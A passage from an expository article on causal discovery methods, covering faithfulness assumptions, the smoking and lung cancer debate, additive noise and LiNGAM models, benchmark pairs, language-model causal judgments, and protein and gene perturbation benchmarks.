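Spirtes and Scheines do not dispute the mathematics, since they wrote the 2003 paper with Robins and Wasserman. In it, the four call the implications for practice controversial and give several points in favour of continuing to use these methods. Uniform consistency is a worst-case standard, and as the sample grows, the troublesome cases have to be ever closer to exact cancellation. Anyone who gives each graph a fixed probability above zero, and spreads that probability smoothly over the possible effect sizes, will regard these cases as increasingly unlikely.

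Many statisticians also rely on faithfulness without saying so. They drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small, which makes sense only if no association means no effect. Requiring uniform consistency would also rule out much of ordinary epidemiology. Even if researchers knew the order of the variables and had measured every common cause, they would have no uniformly consistent test when those causes took very many values, unless they also assumed that risks change smoothly from one value to the next. These are good replies to critics who single out causal discovery, but they don't make discovery any more reliable.

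Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, point out a weakness in the measure-zero argument for faithfulness: infinitely many assumptions fail only on a set of measure zero, so this can't be the reason for choosing faithfulness over the others. They ask instead how well a method could do if it assumed only the Markov condition and there were no hidden common causes. Some methods still find the right equivalence class in almost all worlds, and wherever they succeed, their chance of error stays low under slight changes to the true distribution. Lin and Zhang prove that every such method must fail in worlds where another graph would account for all the independences that the true graph does, and more. So these methods must favor graphs that explain as many independences as possible.

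*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that faithful models are typical in a different sense. Every unfaithful model has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a faithful model stays faithful under small enough changes. This somewhat eases the worry about exact cancellation, but the impossibility proof uses faithful models that lie arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one.

### Stronger assumptions and their price

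The obvious fix is to exclude near-cancellation as well. Zhang and Spirtes define λ-strong faithfulness for variables with a joint normal distribution. It requires every correlation, including those with other variables held fixed, to exceed some fixed λ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. Under this assumption, PC and similar algorithms are uniformly consistent, and so is FCI, even with hidden common causes.

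If λ were 0.05, for instance, a study of 10,000 people could treat any estimate below 0.025 as zero. The chance of wrongly concluding that smoking does not cause disease would then be below 1%, no matter how the hidden cause worked.

The assumption also rules out all weak causes. If rain only occasionally made the pavement wet, the assumption would be false even though no effects had cancelled out. Some graphs also cannot satisfy it for some values of λ. For example, three independent causes of one effect cannot all have a correlation above 0.58 with it, because the squares of the correlations cannot add up to more than 1. Zhang and Spirtes answer that for any smooth distribution over the strengths of the arrows, we can make a violation as improbable as we like by choosing a small enough λ. That is true, but the required sample size grows with 1/λ², so whether this helps in practice depends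 on how small λ has to be.

Uhler and colleagues treated each possible cancellation as a surface in the space of arrow strengths, and a near-violation as a point within a thin layer around one of these surfaces. A model with three linked variables already has six surfaces. As variables and arrows are added, the number of surfaces rises quickly and they become more curved, so the layers fill more of the space.

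They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting and drew the arrow strengths uniformly from between −1 and 1. Among models with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, nearly 100% violated strong faithfulness for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. By the formula above, detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes nearly eight million records, and even with that many, most of these fairly simple systems would contain at least one dependence too faint to detect reliably.

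A single near-violation puts a model in this count, even if it occurs in a test that PC would not run. But when Uhler and colleagues counted only the kinds of test that PC needs to find links, the shares were only slightly lower. The problem is worse if weak arrows are more common than in the distribution they chose, and milder if strong arrows are more common.

The benefit of excluding weak arrows depends on the shape of the graph. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the share of models that have a near-violation. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, the share is at least 9% if the graph is a tree, in which only one path connects any two variables, at least 37% if the links form a single ring, and more than 99.99% if one variable affects another through eight separate intermediaries. In a tree, effects cannot cancel, so only weak arrows cause near-violations, and excluding them removes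 most of the problem. With eight intermediaries, strong effects can cancel too, so excluding weak arrows makes hardly any difference.

Spirtes and Zhang (2014) make a milder assumption in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. It applies only to triangles, which are sets of three variables that are all linked to one another, as in the smoking example. For any two variables in a triangle, their correlation must be at least k times the strength of the arrow between them. This applies whichever other variables we hold fixed, as long as we include the third variable if it is a common effect of the two and leave it out otherwise. With k = 0.1, a smoking effect of 0.73 would require a correlation of at least 0.073, which rules out the near-cancellations in the table. An effect of 0.01 with a correlation of 0.005 is still allowed. An algorithm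 may miss such a weak arrow, but this adds little error to its estimates of effects.

Wang and Spirtes (2021), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, extend this from linear models with normal noise to any distribution without sudden jumps or near-zero probabilities. But their algorithms return "can't tell" more often and leave more arrows without a direction. They also assume that no common cause is missing from the data, so this repair would help if Z were included, but not in the original example, where Z is hidden. Nobody has a way to determine the right k from the data.

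Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds the same problem in nonlinear models. Kugler and colleagues cite experiments by Olko and others (2025), in which near-violations also become more common in nonlinear systems as the number of arrows grows. In their own simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 records, FLOP, a leading search algorithm, did well on sparse graphs but deteriorated rapidly on denser ones. A better search would not have fixed this, because the true graph often no longer had the best score.

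Methods that don't rely on independences have similar trouble. Some, for example, need noise that isn't normally distributed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that as the noise gets closer to normal, the information that distinguishes the true graph from other candidate graphs can become too weak to use.

Two other methods partly avoid this problem. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a four-variable example where a cancellation appears only if a certain pair of variables are held fixed. The paper's algorithm identifies one of the pair as downstream and stops holding it fixed, so it never runs the misleading test. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) uses experiments instead of observational data. In linear models, its version of strong faithfulness fails only if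 some arrow is itself weak, so strong effects that cancel do not make it fail.

### The case against smoking

Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so the case against smoking had to rest on other evidence. Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, registries then recorded large increases among men, some of them 15-fold in the UK, and people at first blamed better diagnosis or car exhaust. Two studies published in German in 1939 and 1943 compared lung cancer patients with people without cancer and found that most of the patients smoked.

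Korteweg (1956) wrote in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* that a "mathematical proof" would never be possible. Korteweg thought people should act against smoking only if there were strong signs that it was an important cause and it was very improbable that something else was the main one.

The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested the best-known "something else", an inborn constitution that might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. In the notation above, b would be zero and ac would be positive, so the hidden cause would create the appearance of an effect instead of concealing a real one.

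Jerome Cornfield replied with a piece of arithmetic in a review that he and several other statisticians and epidemiologists published in 1959. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that a hidden trait explains the association. Let r₁ be the risk of lung cancer for people with the trait and r₀ the lower risk for people without it. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the trait and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Then

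risk for smokers / risk for non-smokers = [r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)] ≤ p₁ / p₀.

The inequality holds because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. It would also have to raise the risk at least ninefold, since the smokers' risk cannot exceed r₁ and the non-smokers' risk cannot be below r₀.

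No trait found in a fifth of non-smokers could meet these demands, because 180% of smokers would need to have it. A trait found in 5% of non-smokers and 90% of smokers would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 19. The same inequality limits cancellation. If smoking multiplied everyone's risk by nine, a harmful trait could hide this completely only if it were at least nine times as common among non-smokers as among smokers. The inequality rules out little when the effect is small, because a trait only 1.1 times as common among smokers could account for a 10% increase in risk. This fits Robins and Wasserman's view that small effects are the ones observational studies cannot settle.

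The bound can be derived without any knowledge of medicine, but concluding that smoking causes cancer requires such knowledge. Researchers had to judge that a trait so closely tied to both smoking and cancer would probably have been discovered. They also had to be satisfied that the way they selected people for their studies had not produced the ninefold difference.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports that time trends were decisive against Fisher's constitution hypothesis in the 1950s. Lung cancer had increased within a few decades, after smoking became widespread, and the inborn constitution of a population does not change that fast. The trends alone would have been poor evidence that smoking was the cause, since car exhaust had increased too. Combined with the studies of individual smokers, they ruled out the main rival explanation.

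The 1959 reviewers conceded that there was more to learn. But they also wrote, as *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts, that a rule against judging before the last evidence is in "would be a novel one for science". The closest thing to an experiment on Fisher's hypothesis was a study, published in 1996, of identical twins of whom only one smoked. Lung cancer was more common among the twins who smoked.

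## Altitude and temperature: direction from two variables

Germany's weather service has published the altitude and average annual temperature of 349 weather stations, which lie between sea level and 2,960 metres. Higher stations are colder by roughly one degree per 100 metres. People can easily tell that altitude is the cause, because a thermometer carried up in a balloon shows a lower temperature, while heating a town does not change its altitude. It is harder for a computer to work out the causal direction from only two columns of numbers labelled X and Y.

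Independence tests can't distinguish X → Y from Y → X, because the two belong to the same equivalence class. Methods for a single pair therefore assume something about the form of the mechanism. Most also assume that one of the two variables causes the other, and that no hidden common cause, feedback or biased selection contributes to the association. Even for the weather stations, this is only roughly true. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Using Observational Data*, point out that Germany's mountains are in the south. The south is otherwise warmer, which should make high stations warmer. They are colder, however, so the direct effect of altitude seems to dominate.

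### Additive noise

Unless we restrict the mechanism, the data always fit both causal directions. For each station, let E be the percentile of its temperature among stations at the same altitude. E is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every altitude, so it is independent of altitude, and altitude and E together determine the temperature exactly. Altitude and an independent random factor therefore seem to produce the temperature. But if we instead take the percentile of each station's altitude among stations with the same temperature, then temperature and an independent random factor seem to produce the altitude.

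Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, break this symmetry by requiring that the random factor is simply added:

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X.

The function f can have almost any shape. N stands for everything else that affects Y, and the model assumes that N has the same distribution at every value of X.

Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, N is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. The six combinations of X and N are equally likely.

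| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| X = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In each row, Y has two equally likely values that are one apart, so the spread of Y is the same at every X. In the columns, X has one possible value when Y is 0 or 3, and two when Y is 1 or 2. A backward model X = g(Y) + M would therefore need a noise term M whose number of possible values changes with Y, so M could not be independent of Y. Changing g does not help, because g only shifts the values of X within a column. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, use this argument about the "corners" of the table to show that an additive noise model on whole numbers can rarely fit in both directions.

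It can do so in special cases. Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, let f(X) be 0 for the two lower values and 2 for the two higher ones, and let N be 0 or 1 as before. The table then consists of two separate square blocks and stays the same when the two variables are swapped.

Even in the first table, the numbers alone are consistent with Y causing X. Y could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. A mechanism could then set X to 0 if Y is 0, to 2 if Y is 3, and otherwise by a coin toss between the two possible values. This would produce identical records. Peters and colleagues therefore need the further principle that if an additive noise model fits in only one direction, that direction is the causal one.

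The argument for this principle is that the reversed world requires a coincidence. The probabilities of Y have to match the mechanism in exactly the way that makes the data fit additive noise from X to Y. If the four values of Y were equally likely instead and the mechanism stayed the same, Y would be 0 in two thirds of the cases with X = 0, but evenly split between 1 and 2 when X = 1. Additive noise would then fit in neither direction. Like faithfulness, the principle excludes such coincidences. Mooij and colleagues call it an empirical assumption and say that nobody can calculate exactly how likely its conclusions are to be true.

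### Straight lines and normal noise

One very common kind of data stays undecided. Suppose X has a normal distribution with variance 1, and

Y = 0.8X + N,

where N is normal with variance 0.36. Then Y also has variance 1, and the same data fit

X = 0.8Y + M,

where M is normal with variance 0.36 and independent of Y. The two models are mirror images of each other.

The reason is that when we predict one variable from another with the best straight line, the errors are always uncorrelated with the variable we predict from. Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. In the small example, if we predict X by its average in each column, the errors are uncorrelated with Y, but they are always 0 when Y is 0 and never 0 when Y is 1. But if two variables have a joint normal distribution, uncorrelated errors are also independent, so they look like independent noise whichever variable we predict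 from.

It therefore helps if the noise is not normal. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) defines a family of models called LiNGAM ("Gaussian" means normal). Its assumptions are that the causal graph has no loops, that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and that the noise terms are independent of one another and not normal. Independent noise terms imply that there are no hidden common causes.

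Every variable in such a system is a weighted sum of noise terms. Independent component analysis can recover these terms and their weights from the data, unless the terms are all normally distributed. With two variables, the cause contains only its own noise term, while the effect contains both. With more variables, the requirement that the graph has no loops determines which noise term belongs to which variable, so the method recovers the whole graph instead of an equivalence class of graphs.

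LiNGAM does not require faithfulness. If researchers had measured Z in the smoking example and the noise had not been normal, the method could have found all three arrows despite the exact cancellation. It still depends on its other assumptions, which, as Shimizu and colleagues note, observational data can never fully confirm.

Curved relations also help identify the direction. Hoyer and colleagues prove that when X and the noise are both normal, a backward model exists only if f is a straight line. More generally, for almost any given f and noise distribution, only a tiny family of distributions of X allows a backward model. The few exceptions include one where the relation is a straight line in one direction and a curve in the other. In simulations with 300 records each, the method found the right direction when the relation was curved enough or the distributions were far enough from normal.

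### The test on the weather stations

For a pair of variables X and Y, Hoyer and colleagues fit a curve that predicts Y from X and test whether the errors are independent of X. They then repeat the test with X and Y swapped. If only one direction passes, they accept it as the causal direction. If both pass, they cannot tell the direction from the data. If neither passes, the true mechanism must be more complicated than the model.

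For the weather stations, the p-value was 0.017 for "altitude causes temperature" and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for "temperature causes altitude". The p-value is the probability of errors that look at least this dependent if they are really independent. The model in which temperature causes altitude can clearly be rejected, but the model in which altitude causes temperature would also fail at the 2% threshold that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations. The conclusion that altitude is the cause therefore depends on how much worse the other model fits.

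Two other data sets gave clearer results. For abalone, a sea snail, "age causes length" had a p-value of 0.19 and the reverse had one below 10⁻¹⁵. For the Old Faithful geyser, the model in which the length of an eruption affects the wait until the next one passed easily, and the reverse failed. When Hoyer and colleagues paired each wait with the eruption after it, neither direction fitted, so the method could not confirm even which came first.

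Mooij and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold is awkward because a fitted curve is never exactly right, and its inaccuracies can make the errors look dependent even if the model is true. They avoid the problem by assuming that additive noise holds in exactly one direction and choosing the direction with the less dependent errors. They prove that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero as the data grow. This guarantee is pointwise, so we cannot use it to work out how many weather stations are enough. Because the method picks the better of the two directions, it nearly always gives an answer, even where Hoyer and colleagues would have rejected both models.

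### A hundred pairs with known answers

To find out how often such methods are right, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets. They chose pairs whose causal direction was known or obvious, such as the age and length of abalone, the hour of the day and electricity consumption, or the size and rent of a flat. They tested 95 and left out five in which a variable consisted of several numbers. They weighted the pairs so that each data set counted once, because pairs from the same data set, such as the seven about abalone, are not independent tests.

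The original additive noise method got 63 ± 10% right, and the best of the related methods that also did well on simulated data got 69 ± 10%. Both scores are unimpressive, since guessing gives 50%. Coin tosses for 37 independent pairs would get at least 63% right between 5% and 10% of the time, and Mooij and colleagues had compared 37 methods, so some could have scored that well by chance. They estimated that a score of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant, and concluded that collecting more pairs was more urgent than inventing more methods. The additive noise method did reasonably well on simulated pairs, even when its assumptions failed, so it probably detects some real evidence of causal direction.

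A different approach, which infers direction from where the data are dense, did worse. It is meant for relations with almost no noise, where additive noise models fit both ways. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Y = X². The values of Y then crowd together near 0, where the curve is flat. If Y were the cause, it would be a strange coincidence that Y is densest exactly where X = √Y is steepest. Earlier studies had reported about 80% accuracy for this approach. It did much worse on the larger collection, and two of the original versions fell to the level of guessing when Mooij and colleagues added random errors a billionth the size of the normal variation in the data.

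Small collections had also made other methods look better than they were. *Score-based Causal Learning in Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports a method that got 7 of the first 8 pairs right but only 66% of the 81 pairs then available. Later results are mixed. *Causal Generative Neural Networks* (2017) uses neural networks to model the mechanisms, allows for hidden common causes, and reports good results compared with the leading methods of its time. But a method called RECI got 58.7% of the pairs right in a 2022 test, and *Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024), which uses a measure from data compression, reports 50.8% on 104 pairs. These papers use different pairs and count them differently, so their scores do not give an exact ranking. The collection had grown to only 108 pairs by 2024, so test cases are still scarce.

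### A change of scale

Changing metres to feet, or Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not affect these methods, but a nonlinear change of scale can. In the small example, suppose someone records Y² instead of Y. The possible values become 0, 1, 4 and 9, and no information is lost. But the two possible values for each X are 1 apart when X is 0, 3 apart when X is 1 and 5 apart when X is 2. The noise therefore depends on X, so additive noise no longer fits forwards. It still does not fit backwards, so the method cannot determine the direction.

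It can also give the wrong answer. Imagine data on many fans, where X is a fan's speed and Y is its loudness in decibels, and suppose the two follow the normal model above, Y = 0.8X + N. Neither direction wins. But decibels are a logarithmic scale, and an engineer might prefer to record the intensity of the sound, I, where Y = log I in suitable units. A given difference in decibels is a larger difference in intensity for a loud fan than for a quiet one, so the spread of I grows with speed, and additive noise does not fit from X to I. In the other direction,

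X = 0.8 log I + M,

and M is still independent of I, because I contains the same information as Y. The method would conclude that sound makes fans turn. More data would only make this conclusion firmer. If the engineer had kept the decibels and put speed on an exponential scale instead, the method would have found the right direction, for no better reason.

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, study a more general model that allows for a distorted scale:

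Y = h(f(X) + N), with N independent of X,

where h is any function that can be undone, such as taking a logarithm. If Y fits this model, so does Y² or log Y (for positive Y), with a different h. The choice of scale therefore no longer affects which directions fit. For the fans, the model fits both ways on either scale, and "can't tell" is the correct answer.

But the repair is only partial, because the more flexible model leaves more cases undecided, including every data set that becomes linear and normal after some change of scale. Zhang and Hyvärinen prove that only five kinds of case are undecidable if the functions and distributions are smooth enough and the noise has no upper or lower limit. One is the kind just described, and the other four need noise from particular families of distributions. If f rises and then falls, so that two values of X give the same result, the direction is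 always identifiable.

The model still requires some scale on which the noise is additive, and there may be none. For example, altitude could affect the average temperature in one way and its variability in another. Estimation is also harder, because one has to find both f and h from the data. The model got all of the first eight pairs right, but eight is very few.

### Asking a language model

People and models that know what the variables represent do much better than these methods. *LMPriors* (2022) gave a language model a description of the two variables in each pair, along with a few worked examples, and asked which was the cause. The model was right 83.5% of the time, compared with the 58.7% mentioned above for RECI, which used only the numbers. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) got even better results on the same pairs with newer language models.

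Language models' answers about causal direction come from background knowledge, so they do not make causal discovery from data any easier. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Causal Parrots* with altitude and temperature. One can infer the direction from measurements, as LiNGAM tries to do, or read in Wikipedia that air gets colder with height. Language models can get around the Causal Hierarchy Theorem because they train on text like Wikipedia's, where people have written down what they learned from experiments and experience. That text already contains the causal information that, under the theorem, must come from outside the observational data. Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models merely recite causal facts and "cannot be causal". The example does not support so strong a claim, but they are surely right that the answer comes from text, which is also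 how most people who know that altitude affects temperature learned it.

The collection of pairs also suits this approach because Mooij and colleagues included a pair only if its direction was known or obvious from the meaning of the variables. A high score therefore mostly shows that a language model can reproduce what people generally agree on. It is weak evidence of how well the model would do on pairs whose direction nobody knows yet, for which a discovery method would be most useful.

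Numbers that don't represent anything familiar are a better test of inference from data. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested language models on simulated data that met LiNGAM's assumptions. LiNGAM consistently found the right direction, but the language models did worse, even with simplified instructions for carrying out the method. A language model that can run code could run LiNGAM itself, but its answer would then depend on LiNGAM's assumptions.

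*LMPriors* uses both names and numbers by adding the language model's log-odds for each direction to those from RECI, which is the right way to combine two independent pieces of evidence. By a rough calculation, the numbers contribute little. The language model's accuracy of 83.5% corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1, and RECI's 58.7% to about 1.4 to 1. If each source's verdicts were all equally reliable and the two sources erred independently, their agreement would raise the odds to about 7 to 1, or 88%. If they disagreed, the language model would still be right 78% of the time.

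## Proteins in immune cells: discovery checked by experiment

It is not obvious which molecules in a living cell affect which others, but biologists can often check by blocking one molecule and seeing which others change. Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, ran a causal discovery algorithm on data from human immune cells and compared the result with known biology. They also tested one of the less familiar causal links it found with a new experiment. Researchers have used the study's data to test discovery methods ever since.

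### Eleven molecules in nine conditions

When a T cell, a type of immune cell, receives an outside signal, molecules inside it activate one another in long chains, often by attaching phosphate groups. Sachs and colleagues used a flow cytometer to measure 11 molecules in each of 5,400 individual cells. Nine were proteins in their phosphate-carrying forms, and two were fatty molecules.

The cells came from nine conditions. In two, they received only general stimulation. In the other seven, a chemical acted on a specific part of the network, inhibiting it in five cases and activating it in two. The data are therefore mostly interventional. This helps identify the direction of causation, because blocking a molecule can change molecules downstream of it but not those upstream.

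The algorithm searched for graphs with few arrows that fit the data well. Sachs and colleagues averaged 500 high-scoring graphs and kept the 17 arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them. Of these links, 15 were well established, although the algorithm drew one of them backwards. The other two had appeared in at least one earlier paper. The graph lacked three well-established arrows.

This is much better than guessing. Eleven molecules form 55 pairs, and 18 of these had a well-established link. Someone who drew 17 links at random would get about 17 × 18/55 ≈ 5.6 of them right.

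One of the two less familiar arrows went from the protein Erk to the protein Akt. Earlier evidence for it came from colon cancer cells, and none of the nine conditions had acted directly on Erk. The graph implied that suppressing Erk would change Akt but not a third protein, PKA, even though Erk and PKA were correlated. Sachs and colleagues tested this with short pieces of RNA that stop a cell from making a chosen protein. When they suppressed Erk1, one of the two forms of Erk, the active form of Akt fell sharply (p = 0.00009) and PKA showed no clear change (p = 0.28). Suppressing the other form, Erk2, had no effect on Akt. The original data combined the two forms into one variable, so the graph could not have shown which form affected Akt.

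Sachs and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 1,200 cells without any interventions. It found only ten links, eight of them established or reported, and could not give a direction to any. It missed ten known links. The researchers concluded that interventions are critical, especially for finding directions. But this data set was also less than a quarter the size of the full one, and when they used only 420 cells drawn from the full data, the result got worse by 11 arrows. The small sample may therefore explain some of the missing links, and perhaps some of the missing directions.

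### An imperfect answer key

Later studies often score a method by how many of the textbook arrows it finds in these data. This is a reasonable rough check, but the textbook network doesn't describe these cells perfectly.

Signalling networks contain many feedback loops, in which a molecule affects others that in turn affect it. A graph without loops cannot represent them, and Sachs and colleagues think this limitation is the most likely reason for the three missing arrows. Recording how the molecules change over time might help, but researchers have to fix the cells chemically to measure the proteins inside them, so they cannot measure the same cell twice. All the measurements come from 15 minutes after stimulation, so an effect that came and went within five minutes might leave little trace.

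Much of the textbook network also comes from studies of other kinds of cell. The evidence for the arrow from PKC to PKA, the second of the two less familiar ones, came from rat heart muscle. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* reports that the same inhibitor can have different effects in different biological contexts. A textbook arrow may therefore be absent from T cells, and an arrow that isn't in the textbook may be real. If the answer key contained only well-established arrows, the link from Erk to Akt would count as a mistake, although it is the one the new experiment confirmed.

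As with the light switch and the lamp, whether an arrow is correct depends on which variables the graph includes. The protein Raf can carry phosphate groups at several sites, but the data include only one of them. PKC affects the protein Mek through two of the others, so the graph has a direct arrow from PKC to Mek, which Sachs and colleagues count as correct. If they had measured all the sites, the same arrow would presumably have been wrong.

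With about 20 arrows in the key and several of them in doubt, a method that finds two more than its rival is not clearly better. Later analyses have not found a clear winner. Shah, Hayot-Sasson and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Optimal Experimental Design for Genome-Scale Biological Network Recovery*, note that two algorithms designed to use interventions, GIES and IGSP, did about equally well on these data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, ran several popular methods on the same data and found that none did best consistently, though some had been far ahead on simulated data.

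### Sorting by variance

Real systems with known graphs are scarce, so researchers mostly test discovery methods on simulated data. They draw a random graph, choose random strengths for its arrows, generate data and see whether the method can recover the graph. On such tests, two newer methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM, came very close to the true graphs, even in cases where theory suggests that the data should not determine the graph. Reisach and colleagues found that sorting the variables by variance works equally well.

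In these simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise. The noise adds variance, so variance tends to grow along the arrows from cause to effect. The weights typically lie between 0.5 and 2 in size, and about two thirds of them exceed 1. A weight above 1 in size always makes the effect more variable than the cause, unless other paths interfere. In the simulations of Reisach and colleagues, an average of more than 94% of directed paths led from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance.

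Reisach and colleagues turned this into a deliberately crude method called *sortnregress*. It puts the variables in order of variance, predicts each one from those before it, and draws arrows to it from the useful predictors. It did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, *sortnregress* did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS also did much worse. Neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM could then recover the true graph or even its equivalence class.

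To see what goes wrong, suppose the distance of a taxi trip, in kilometres, has variance 1. The fare, in pounds, rises by 1 per kilometre and also includes waiting charges, which are independent of distance and have variance 1. The fare then has variance 2. NOTEARS favours the graph with the smallest total squared error. For two variables, this is the variance of the supposed cause plus the variance left in the supposed effect after predicting it from the cause.

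| Unit of distance | Error if distance causes fare | Error if fare causes distance | Preferred cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| kilometres | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | distance |
| metres | 1,000,000 + 1 = 1,000,001 | 2 + 500,000 = 500,002 | fare |

With distance in metres, the method gives the result that higher fares make trips longer, even though nothing about the taxis has changed. With two variables, this criterion always picks the one with the lower variance as the cause. If distance and waiting charges are both normally distributed, we can't tell from the data whether distance or fare is the cause, as with any straight-line relation with normal noise.

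The PC algorithm does not have this problem, because changing units does not affect which variables are independent. The original procedure for fitting LiNGAM was sensitive to units, but a 2011 version is not.

Variance can be a legitimate clue if someone knows that the noise terms all have the same variance in the units used, but it is hard to see how anyone would know this about a real system. Measuring the variables in the same unit is not enough. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

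Rescaling all the variables to variance 1 doesn't completely solve the problem with simulations either. In a chain of four variables where every weight is 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling makes the variances equal but doesn't change the correlations. A program could learn that correlations tend to rise along the arrows, a pattern that comes from how people write simulations, and use it to guess the direction of the chain, which independence tests cannot determine.

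In the T-cell data, variance is almost useless as a guide to causal direction. Reisach and colleagues found that only 57% of the paths in the accepted network run from lower to higher variance, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Suppressing genes one at a time

Much larger experimental data sets now exist for genes. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, biologists can suppress a single gene in each cell and then count the RNA it makes from its other genes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such experiments. One has about 163,000 leukaemia cells and interventions on 622 genes, and the other has about as many cells from the retina and interventions on 383. Both also include more than 10,000 control cells with no gene suppressed.

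Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark scores methods in two other ways. The first compares their predicted arrows with databases of known interactions. The second uses a fifth of the cells, held back from the methods. For each predicted arrow from gene A to gene B, it measures how far suppressing A shifts the distribution of B. It also samples pairs for which the method predicts no effect and counts how often there is one.

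Chevalley and colleagues found no advantage for methods that use the interventions over those that use only the control cells, though in theory there should be one. GIES, which uses interventions, did no better than GES, the version that doesn't. The best method that used interventions was DCDI, a neural-network method. On the leukaemia cells it ranked second, behind GRNBoost, which simply uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others, and ahead of *sortnregress*. On the retinal cells, *sortnregress* ranked first, GRNBoost second and DCDI third.

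*Sortnregress* may succeed because variance is informative about causal order among genes, which are all measured in the same unit. But its success may also come from the scoring. The benchmark measures shifts in units of gene activity, so arrows into highly variable genes can score well because those genes can shift more.

The results were poor partly because most of the causal methods could not handle hundreds of genes at once. Chevalley and colleagues had to split the genes into small groups, so genes in one group could be hidden common causes of genes in another. Gene networks also contain feedback, and many of the measurements are zero, which is a poor fit for methods that assume normally distributed noise.

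So the failure showed only that these algorithms made poor use of interventions, not that interventions are uninformative. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest whose winning methods did benefit from them. One of these methods later became PSGRN, which Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PSGRN*, tested on the same leukaemia cells. It starts from correlations between genes and trains a classifier to refine them. When it used only control cells, about 70% of its 1,000 best pairs turned out to involve a real effect. When it used all the interventions, 99.5% did. On the retinal cells, the figure from control cells alone was only 38%.

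Another top method, Mean Difference, is very simple. It tests whether gene A affects gene B by comparing B's average activity in cells where A is suppressed with its average in control cells. It did slightly better than PSGRN on the leukaemia cells. But the benchmark then checks almost the same difference in other cells from the same experiment, so a high score mostly shows that the measured effects are repeatable. It doesn't show that the effects are direct. If A affects B and B affects C, Mean Difference will also report an arrow from A to C, and that arrow will raise its score.

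Song and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, withholding all the cells for some of the suppressed genes. Mean Difference cannot make predictions for these genes, but PSGRN can, and the shifts for its chosen pairs were on average more than twice as large as for GRNBoost's. However, much of PSGRN's advantage in the ordinary test seems to come from correlation. On a summary score for the leukaemia cells, PSGRN got 0.32 and choosing the 1,000 most correlated pairs got 0.29, compared with 0.12 for GRNBoost and 0.10 for DCDI.

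Some researchers hope to fill in missing experiments with neural networks that predict what suppressing a gene would do. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that top methods from the contest missed fewer links when such predictions were added to real data. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested four other models and found that they exaggerate effects and make the inferred causal networks worse.

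In the newest comparison, *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested methods on both simulated and real cells. The table gives scores for simulated networks of ten genes without measurement noise. A score of 1 is perfect, and wrong arrows lower the score more than missing ones do.

| Method | Approach | Score |
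|---|---|---|
| AVICI | neural network trained on simulated examples | 0.92 |
| DCDI | neural networks that model each mechanism | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | change in average activity | 0.80 |
| GIES | search for the best-scoring graph | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | prediction that makes no explicit use of interventions | 0.53 |

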